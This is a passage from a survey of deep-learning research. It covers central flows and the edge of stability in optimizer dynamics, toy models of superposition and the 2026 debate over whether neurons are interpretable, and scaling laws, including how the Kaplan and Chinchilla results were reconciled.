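In the two-weight example, this gives σ² = 8, so a typical swing is about 2.8, which is the swing size at which the curvature stopped rising. With several unstable directions, σ² becomes a matrix determined by similar conditions. Below the threshold, the penalty disappears and the flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, known as gradient flow.

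The derivation is informal, so the evidence for the central flow comes from experiments. Cohen and colleagues tested six architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers, on a subset of CIFAR-10 or on a task of sorting sequences. The real weights generally stayed close to the central flow, while gradient flow drifted away from them once training reached the edge of stability. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the swings along each unstable direction. The last result is the most impressive, because the predicted size follows from requiring the sharpness to stay constant, without any fitting to data.

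The predictions get worse at high learning rates, after large spikes, and in networks with abrupt nonlinearities such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. They are also less accurate for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, than for squared error. Computing the flow takes so much computation that Cohen and colleagues could test it only on small networks.

They also studied RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and a simplified version with one step size for all weights. Like Adam, RMSProp divides each step by the size of recent gradients. Many people believed that this adapts the steps to the curvature, and the central flow explains how it can, even though RMSProp never measures curvature. Larger swings make the gradients larger, which shrinks the steps until the swings stop growing. In the simplified version, the step size therefore hovers around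 2/S, the largest stable value.

Cohen and colleagues also used the flow to run an ablation that is impossible with the real optimizer, where the same oscillations adjust the step size and lower the curvature. They deleted only the curvature penalty from the flow's equations for RMSProp. The altered flow moved into sharper regions, where it had to take smaller steps, and in the long run it trained more slowly.

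*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, November 2026) derives central flows for momentum, Adam and AdamW. Adam rescales every weight's step, so the relevant sharpness is that of the rescaled loss. With Adam's usual momentum setting, this sharpness has a threshold of 38/η. On two of three small image networks, Adam's central flow stayed roughly twenty to thirty times closer to Adam's real path than the naive continuous version did, and on the third about six times closer. Additional unstable directions still make the flow less accurate. In a long run with plain gradient descent, the central flow's error grew about tenfold when a second direction reached the threshold, but stayed far smaller than gradient flow's. All the experiments used full-batch training on 5,000 photographs.

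### Putting the random batches back

Random batches change the stability threshold because each batch has its own curvature. Suppose the learning rate η is 0.02 and the average curvature along some direction is 90, which would be stable in full-batch training because it is below 2/η = 100. If half of the batches have a curvature of 40 and the other half 140, each step multiplies the error by either 0.2 or −1.8. These factors have an average square of 1.64, so the expected squared error grows by 64% per step. Noise can therefore make training unstable while the average curvature is still well below 2/η.

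This fits an older observation that small batches keep the sharpness lower. It also means measuring the average sharpness isn't enough to tell whether training is at the edge. Andreyev and Beneventano proposed measuring the curvature batch by batch, and found that the result hovers around 2/η. Most of their experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent on small photographs.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, developed a test for the edge of stability that works for language models trained with AdamW. They take a saved version of the model and replace the loss on each batch with its quadratic approximation. Then they simulate training on these approximations at various learning rates, using the same batches each time, to find the lowest rate at which the weights diverge. If that rate is close to the one used in the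 real run, the model is at the edge of stability.

Unlike the quadratic example above, the loss of a language model curves downwards in some directions, like a hilltop. On a quadratic approximation, the weights slide away in those directions at any learning rate, although they don't in the real model. Cai and colleagues found this negative curvature throughout training. After the initial warm-up, it was less than a tenth as large as the greatest positive curvature. They added just enough positive curvature to cancel it before running the simulations.

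They applied the test to more than 3,000 saved versions from over 100 training runs, with models of 43 to 787 million parameters. At many of these points, the critical learning rate was close to the real one. In one example, the simulation stayed stable at the real learning rate and blew up at 1.2 times that rate. There were also clear exceptions:

- With small batches, the simulations in one series of runs stayed stable at every learning rate tested, except early in training.
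- After a large enough cut in the learning rate, the model left the edge and didn't come back during the run. After smaller cuts, it could return.
- When the learning rate was far too high, training went past the edge. At a peak rate of 0.04, the critical rate was on average only a tenth of the real one, and the final loss was worse.

The edge of stability is therefore common in language-model training, at least at these sizes, but not universal. The test shows where training takes place relative to the threshold, but not whether oscillations lower the curvature and keep the model there, as they do in the full-batch experiments. Testing that would require intervening on the oscillations, which nobody seems to have tried at this scale.

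Cai and colleagues also noticed that the edge appears at a larger batch size on datasets where large batches still train well. This could help people choose batch sizes, but the comparison covers only five datasets, and both quantities come from the same runs.

There is less evidence on larger models. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kalra and others that reports progressive sharpening and similar behaviour at the edge in models of up to 7 billion parameters trained with AdamW. The paper itself examines what remains of the phenomenon under Muon, in models of 22 million to 1 billion parameters.

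On a one-weight quadratic at the threshold, the loss stays the same from one step to the next, and each step exactly reverses the previous one. Chen and colleagues found that with Muon, a version of sharpness adapted to the optimizer still levelled off near its threshold and the loss stayed nearly the same between steps, but successive steps were far from opposite. In a run with a 130-million-parameter model, they were nearly perpendicular. The picture of weights bouncing between two walls of a valley therefore describes Muon poorly, at least with small batches. Larger batches made successive steps closer to opposite.

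They also raised the learning rate partway through training in their two smaller models. This could increase the loss at first and still lead to a lower final validation loss, so a short-term rise is not by itself a reason to reduce the learning rate. However, they studied Muon without momentum, which the version people use includes.

### Why does the sharpness rise in the first place?

Self-stabilization explains why the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, but not why it rises in the first place. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they didn't know why it rises, and the paper on central flows still calls progressive sharpening "theoretically unexplained".

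Some clues come from the 2021 experiments, which found less sharpening in wider networks, in shallower ones and on easier tasks. The effect of width fits with lazy training, in which the curvature barely changes. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) likewise links sharpening to feature learning. The loss function also matters, since with cross-entropy the sharpness typically drops at the end of training. This happens because the loss becomes very flat once the network assigns high probability to its correct answers.

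Researchers have proved that sharpening occurs in some simple models, including two-layer linear networks. *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (2025) proves that sharpness rises and later self-stabilizes in one such model. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) uses a minimal model to study how data difficulty, network depth and random batches affect the rise. These proofs show that sharpening doesn't require a complicated network, but they don't establish that it has the same cause in a transformer.

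*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) criticizes earlier work for assuming that sharpness rises without giving a mechanism. It proposes that sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilize and the learning rate leaves room for it to grow. These conditions seem to describe when sharpness rises more than why it does.

Central flows are unlikely to provide the answer on their own. They take the loss function as given, so they apply to many architectures but can't identify which layers or which features of the data make the loss sharper.

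## Superposition: a toy model of how networks store features

Researchers can study the edge of stability without asking what the network is learning. Other researchers want to find out which numbers inside a trained network stand for a cat's ear or a French word. They soon ran into a puzzle, and the best-known attempt to solve it uses a network with a single table of weights.

### Neurons with unrelated meanings

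The obvious way to start interpreting a network is to study its neurons, here meaning units whose outputs pass through a nonlinearity. Researchers collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and look for what they have in common. In InceptionV1, an early image classifier, many neurons respond to one recognizable thing, such as a curve, but one responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic, and a neuron with a single meaning monosemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) cites the InceptionV1 example to argue that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

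A network may have more features to store than it has neurons, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. The outputs of a layer with m units form a point in m-dimensional space, and many researchers think of each feature as a direction in that space. At most m directions can be perpendicular to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m. A layer could therefore store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too.

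Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, a network with two neurons and two features could store each feature along a diagonal, so that both neurons respond to both features even though each feature could have its own neuron. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) therefore built a network in which they knew all the features and could see how each one was stored.

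### The model and its assumptions

The network compresses a list x of n features into a shorter list h of m numbers, then tries to rebuild x:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each of these directions. The bias b shifts the results, and ReLU sets negative ones to zero. Training minimizes the sum of the features' squared errors, each weighted by an importance Iᵢ.

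| In the toy model | What this assumes about real networks |
|---|---|
| Each entry of x is one feature | A network's activity breaks down into separate features, as if it were a compressed version of a larger network with one neuron per feature |
| A feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise random between 0 and 1 | Most features are rarely active, just as most patches of a photograph contain no dog's head |
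| n is larger than m | There are more useful features than neurons |
| Features have different importances | Some features help with the task more than others |
| Features occur independently | It matters little that some, such as fur and ears, tend to occur together |
| W is linear | Features are directions, and their contributions add up |
| The output should equal the input | Storage can be studied separately from computation |

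In later experiments, Elhage and colleagues relaxed the assumptions about independence and computation. The data were synthetic because nobody has a list of the true features of a real network. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) add in a follow-up, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, that the model covers only training on unlimited data, where a network can't overfit.

### Why sparse features share space

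In one experiment, the network had to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it arranged all five in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, such a network with n dimensions stores only the n most important features, however sparse they are.

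The loss explains the difference. Without the ReLU, it is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the second is the cost of interference. With the ReLU and only one feature active, a negative overlap Wᵢ · Wⱼ costs nothing, because the output becomes zero, which is the right answer. These are the costs for five equally important features, with directions of length 1, no bias, and the active feature at full strength:

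| Arrangement in two dimensions | Cost without ReLU | Cost with ReLU, one feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular features, three left out | 3 | 3 |
| Two opposite pairs, one left out | 5 | 1 |
| Pentagon | 7.5 | 0.95 |

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. The others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. Suppose the first feature has the value 1 and the rest are zero:

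| | Active feature | Its two neighbours | The other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before bias and ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| With ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| With ReLU and a bias of −0.31 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| With ReLU, a bias of −0.45 and directions of length 1.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row looks perfect, but the same settings would turn a feature value of 0.5 into 0.28. Training leads to a compromise, with a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions.

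This works only if features are rarely active at the same time. If two features that aren't neighbours both equal 1, a network with ReLU and no bias outputs 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the inactive feature between them. Two or more of the five features are active in 81% of inputs when each feature is zero half the time, but in only 8% when each is zero 90% of the time.

### An abrupt change and regular shapes

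Elhage and colleagues found that features switch abruptly between being ignored, sharing dimensions with other features, and having a dimension of their own. The smallest example has one dimension and two equally important features, each active with probability p. Ignoring the second feature and always outputting its average gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4. Storing the two in opposite directions without a bias gives a loss of p²/3, because errors occur only when both are active. The two losses are equal at p = 0.57, and below that point sharing gives the lower loss. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, the losses are equal at p = 0.16 instead. The best weights change abruptly where the losses are equal, and the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained showed the same sharp boundary.

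With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, they measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, a feature in an opposite pair scores 1/2, and a feature at a corner of a pentagon scores 2/5. As Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity, the features clustered at a few such fractions, including 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electric charges spread out on a sphere. The researchers say some of the geometry seems "too elegant to be true", and they suspect that it is partly peculiar to their model.

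Real features differ in frequency and often occur together, which distorts the shapes. When one of five features became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and that feature disappeared. Features that occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions. If there was room for only one of them, they merged into a single direction. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies a version of the model in which all features are equally important. It distinguishes partial superposition, where the network leaves out some features, from full superposition, where it represents them all.

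### Adding neurons to the model

The pentagon can't explain why a single neuron responds to both cats and cars, because the individual numbers in h have no special meaning. Rotating all the directions in W together leaves WᵀW and every output unchanged. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for units that a nonlinearity singles out, so they also study a version of the model with a ReLU on the hidden layer.

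In one version, the network had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Computing an absolute value exactly takes two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can do this for only 20 features. When each feature was active 30% of the time, every neuron handled a single feature. At 1%, some neurons handled one feature and others were polysemantic, meaning they handled several. At 0.1%, all the neurons were highly polysemantic. Superposition can therefore occur in layers that compute with features as well as in layers that store them.

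Many neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and small weights for several secondary ones. Their strongest activations would seem to reflect a single feature, while their weaker ones would reflect a mixture. Researchers had already seen this pattern in language models. Elhage and colleagues considered such agreement with observed polysemanticity the best evidence that their model was relevant, but the example of the two diagonal features shows why that evidence is indirect.

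### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer stores features in superposition, someone who wants to read it needs to recover the directions. Researchers took up sparse autoencoders for this purpose. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that turns the activations h of the first into a much longer list f, most of which is zero, and then rebuilds h from it. In a common version:

f = ReLU(Eh + c), ĥ = Df + d

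Training adjusts E, c, D and d to minimize ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣfᵢ. The second term keeps f sparse. In the pentagon example, a successful autoencoder would turn the two hidden numbers back into five features. In 2024 Anthropic used the method to extract millions of features from the large language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it.

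The toy model is easier to check than a language model because we know what its five features are. Even a random network can yield features that look convincing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare this to a brain scan of a dead salmon that seemed to show the fish reacting to pictures of people. They want researchers to test every explanation against explicit alternatives. The method also has practical drawbacks. In 2026, Anthropic reported that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or other things irrelevant to safety.

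The toy model is still useful for testing such tools. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms and applies it to the toy model, where the right answer is known to be one mechanism per column of W. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer, which is a step closer to real networks, and looked for interference weights in it. These are connections between features that exist only because the features share space, and they do nothing useful. Anthropic researchers had earlier seen many unused connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku and suggested, without further evidence, that they were interference.

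*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses the toy model to explain why larger language models have a lower loss. If a network stores only the most common features, its loss depends on how frequent the missing ones are. The loss then follows a power law in the network's width only if the feature frequencies also follow a power law (the next section covers such scaling laws). In strong superposition, the network represents nearly all the features, and interference between them causes most of the loss. The squared overlap of two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. Liu, Liu and Gore found that loss in the toy model was inversely proportional to width in this regime, largely regardless of the feature frequencies. They report that large language models are in strong superposition and quantitatively match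 the toy model's predictions. This is better evidence for superposition in real models than polysemantic neurons are, though other theories might predict a similar relationship between loss and width.

### Are the neurons clean after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misinterpreted the neurons they studied. He had helped start the argument for superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to store a car feature by spreading it into unrelated dog neurons. He now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination of neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure for superposition.

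He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of those in the retrained network's last layer were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, but did not mix unrelated concepts.

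For language models, Cammarata's evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in modern language models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so he counts the two sides, or poles, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He says the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single thing. He attributes much of the apparent mixing to the gradual growth of a neuron's job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

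In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which, like OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a few of its subnetworks ("experts") per token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neuron activations to zero at each step raised the loss by 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested. Given the description, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was removed, simulating its strong activations from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

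Random text is an easy comparison, and 2.9% isn't obviously small. A model trained with 40% less computation would lose about that much, according to the curves that Moonshot fitted to its own models in its study of Muon. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Still, predicting and simulating a neuron is a much stronger test than looking at the inputs that activate it most.

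In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute instead of what activates them. Each transformer layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these lists and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B looks polysemantic from its inputs because it activates for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases.

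In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers, and that they steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. If so, training a sparse autoencoder may often be unnecessary.

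Critics have started to check the claims. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. That is a lot of neurons to read for one token, although the increase doesn't make any single neuron less clean. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way each model sorts tokens among its experts. inneratom-ai hasn't yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the sorting depends less on the token, or tested the 90% figure. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, expects at least some of Goodfire's results to carry over to the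 large labs' closed models, but notes that nobody outside the labs can check.

### Which claim is in trouble

The 2026 results challenge the claim that polysemantic neurons in real networks are mostly due to superposition. The retrained InceptionV1 is the strongest evidence, because it had the same size and data as the original, so a shortage of neurons alone can't have made the original unreadable. The language-model results are harder to interpret. The toy model with neurons also predicted clean strong activations and mixed weak ones, so a high score on strong activations alone doesn't rule out superposition. Elhage and colleagues had also predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition, so Goodfire's choice of model favoured its result. However, Cammarata found dense and mixture-of-experts models roughly similar.

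None of this affects the toy model's result that a small ReLU network trained on sparse, independent features packs them into fewer dimensions. The residual stream may well do the same, and clean neurons would be a reason to think so. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons across its 32 layers, all writing to a stream with 4,096 dimensions. Unless most of them write the same few features, their directions have to overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the stream needs compression far more than the neurons do.

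The evidence on neurons also doesn't test the toy model's assumption that features are directions whose contributions add up. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths when added to its activations. In the toy model, adding more of the same direction could only add more of the same feature. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but steer towards an unrelated third task when added together. He searched for these vectors deliberately, so they show that a language model can treat directions this way, but not how often it does so with the features it has learned.

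## Scaling laws and learning-rate transfer: predicting large runs from small ones

The minimal settings in this section are small transformers trained on ordinary text. They differ from large language models mainly in size, whereas the toy model of superposition keeps almost nothing of a language model except the need to represent more features than it has dimensions. Researchers measure how the results change as the small models grow, then extrapolate to a larger model that nobody has trained yet. Companies go on to train large models anyway, so they find out whether the predictions were right.

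### Straight lines on a logarithmic plot

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on larger and larger portions of datasets for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four areas, the error on new examples followed a power law in the number m of training examples:

error ≈ a·m^β

The exponent β is negative, and on a log-log plot this curve is a straight line with slope β. Earlier theory had mostly predicted −0.5 or −1, but the measured exponents were between −0.07 and −0.35. A hundred times as much data cuts the error to 10% of its original value if the exponent is −0.5, but only to 55% if it is −0.128, the value for translation. Better architectures moved the line down but didn't make it steeper.

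Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found similar laws for transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When a model has plenty of text to learn from, its loss depends on the number of parameters N as

L = (N_c/N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. Halving the loss this way would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. The loss also followed power laws in the number of training tokens D, with an exponent of 0.095, and in the training compute C, with an exponent of 0.050. Whether a model of a given size was deep and narrow or shallow and wide hardly mattered.

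Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations in training, which is roughly C = 6ND for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. For each token, the forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, and calculating the gradient takes about four more operations per parameter.

### How large should the model be?

With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues found that as compute C increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and found that model size and data should both grow roughly as C^0.50. For a hundred times as much compute, the first result implies a model 29 times as large trained on 3.5 times as much text,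 while the second implies increasing both tenfold.

Developers had been following the first. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Gopher, an earlier model from the same lab as the 2022 study, has 280 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens. To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues used Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. It also takes less compute to run. This was a good test of the claim that Gopher was too large for its compute budget, but a weaker test of the exponent, since many other exponents would also have favoured a smaller model.

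The exponent came from three methods. One took the lowest loss that any model reached at each amount of compute (0.50). Another compared models of different sizes at nine fixed budgets (0.49). The last fitted a formula to all the runs (0.46):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the costs of having a finite model and finite data. On a fixed budget, making the model 1% larger means using 1% less data, which lowers the middle term by α percent and raises the last by β percent. At the best size these effects cancel, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Replacing D with C/6N then gives

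N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

The exponent is therefore one half if the loss falls equally fast with parameters and data.

### Why the two teams disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Researchers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, but Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so their shorter runs stopped before the rate had fallen much.

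Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this by reproducing the older result and then correcting its setup one step at a time. They trained models with 5 to 901 million parameters on two collections of web text, in more than 900 runs:

| Setup, with each change added to the last | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
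|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 study | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting value is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.88 and then adjusted it to 0.73 to account for the effect of large batches. Porian and colleagues also reproduced the adjusted figure, getting 0.72.

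The schedule made little difference. The other three problems all distorted the results for small models most:

- **The output layer.** The 2020 study left out the layer that turns the network's final numbers into a score for each token. This layer is about 90% of the smallest models in the later study but only about 10% of the largest. Leaving it out makes small models look much smaller than they are, so the best size seems to grow faster.
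- **Warmup.** Training starts with a low learning rate and raises it gradually. In the 2020 study this took about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models had to train for longer than was otherwise best just to get through it.
- **Batch size.** With half a million tokens per batch, the best small models took only a few hundred steps.

Together, the corrections account for the gap, though each one's share might depend on the order in which they are made. With all of them applied, the predicted model size for Chinchilla's compute budget was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size, even though that budget is about 23,000 times the largest one used for the fit.

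Pearce and Song (2024) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. They simulated the Chinchilla study with small models and the 2020 way of counting parameters, and got exponents close to the 2020 ones.

The 2020 paper already showed that its compute and data laws would conflict at large scale. According to the compute law, the loss of the best models should fall as C^−0.050. But the recommended amount of data grew so slowly that, by the data law, the loss could fall only as about C^−0.03. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the two laws would conflict at around 10²⁴ operations, give or take a factor of ten, a range that includes the budget later used for Gopher. They guessed that models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. If data grows as C^0.50 instead, the data law allows the loss to fall as C^−0.048,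 which nearly removes the conflict.

### A mistake in the better study

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tested the formula in the Chinchilla paper. They didn't have the paper's data, so they recovered 245 runs from a published figure, reading each loss from the colour of a dot. The formula fitted these points badly. It also implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla was trained on 20. The Chinchilla paper gave the exponent an uncertainty range of 0.454 to 0.455, which is so narrow that it would have taken around 600,000 training runs to justify.

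The original team confirmed that they had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changed the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Besiroglu and colleagues refit the formula and got an exponent of 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

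Their values are E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. They give the following losses for three ways of spending Gopher's budget:

| Choice | Parameters | Tokens | Model term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 formula | 800 billion | 120 billion | 0.035 | 0.185 | 2.04 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

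The best choice by this formula is 72 billion parameters, almost exactly Chinchilla's size. The first row is the least reliable, because the formula fits poorly when a model is trained on fewer than one token per parameter.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found another discrepancy in the Chinchilla paper, whose parameter counts differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by the models' published dimensions. The optimal ratio remains about 20 tokens per parameter despite this difference. They then deliberately distorted the counts and found that multiplying them all by a constant doesn't change the exponents, while adding a constant to each does. An added constant is a large share of a small model's count and a negligible share of a large one's, so it changes the slope of the fitted line. Leaving out the output layer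 had much the same effect as adding a constant.

This is one of the better examples of reproducibility in deep learning, because several groups found specific errors, checked that each had the supposed effect, and arrived at the same exponent. The best ratio isn't always 20 tokens per parameter, though. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that it is lower when the data is better. Developers who expect heavy use of a model also often train a smaller one for much longer than this ratio implies, because a smaller model costs less to run.

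### How good the forecasts are now

Most recent studies predict the loss of larger models to within a percent or two. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits curves to the Chinchilla runs with up to 4 billion parameters and predicts the losses of the larger runs, which were already finished, with an average error of 1.3% for a power law and 0.8% for a more flexible curve. In *Predict before you train* (2026), the researchers fitted a scaling law for transformers trained on particle-physics data before training five larger models, whose losses were all within 0.7% of the prediction.

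The predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only 1.3%, so a forecast with a 1% error can't be used to choose reliably between two similar designs. A company can still use it to estimate roughly what loss a run will reach and to notice if something goes wrong during the run.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the Chinchilla formula makes systematic errors when a large model sees little text or a small one sees a great deal. The formula treats the shortage of parameters and the shortage of data as separate costs. They let the two interact by adding one exponent:

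L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1 this is the old formula. On their own runs, the new formula cut the average error for the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%, but there were only three such models. On seven large models from another group, it barely helped, reducing the error from 2.5% to 2.3%. The advantage was clearer when they fitted both formulas only to runs that used little compute. When these were small models trained on varying amounts of text, the error for the largest models was 14.6% with the old formula and 1.2% with the new one. When they were models of varying size trained on little text, the errors were 9.8% and 1.5%.

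Changing the data can also make a forecast inaccurate. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports that when the training text varies in quality and some of it repeats, the usual power law predicts better results than training achieves at high compute. Even if nothing changes, a forecast becomes less certain the further it extends beyond the fitted runs, because the exponent is uncertain. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) illustrates this with artificial data.

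Several researchers had concluded that models below about 100 million parameters are too unreliable to predict how larger ones will behave. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute this to poor tuning of the hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate and batch size that people choose before training. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64 combinations it was visible, and with 256 it was accurate.

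Small models need this much searching because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. This could also partly explain why the advantage of new optimizers often seems to shrink with model size. Lourie and colleagues still don't recommend extrapolating the loss very far from small models, because small errors add up. They prefer to use small models for qualitative questions, such as where in a transformer to put the normalization layers.

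### A predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

The loss is an average over every token in a large sample of text. Few of those tokens depend on, say, adding two numbers correctly, so a model could learn addition without visibly changing the average. Kaplan and colleagues expected something like this and compared it to economic growth, where the smooth total doesn't reveal which technologies will appear.

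Abilities have been harder to forecast. An earlier study by Lourie and others found that as few as 39% of the tasks examined improved predictably with scale. On other tasks, researchers have seen scores jump suddenly, fall as models grow, or fall and then rise. A later section covers how much the choice of metric causes the jumps. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe loss prediction as routine and cite some success on benchmarks, but they consider predicting capabilities, biases and robustness an open challenge.

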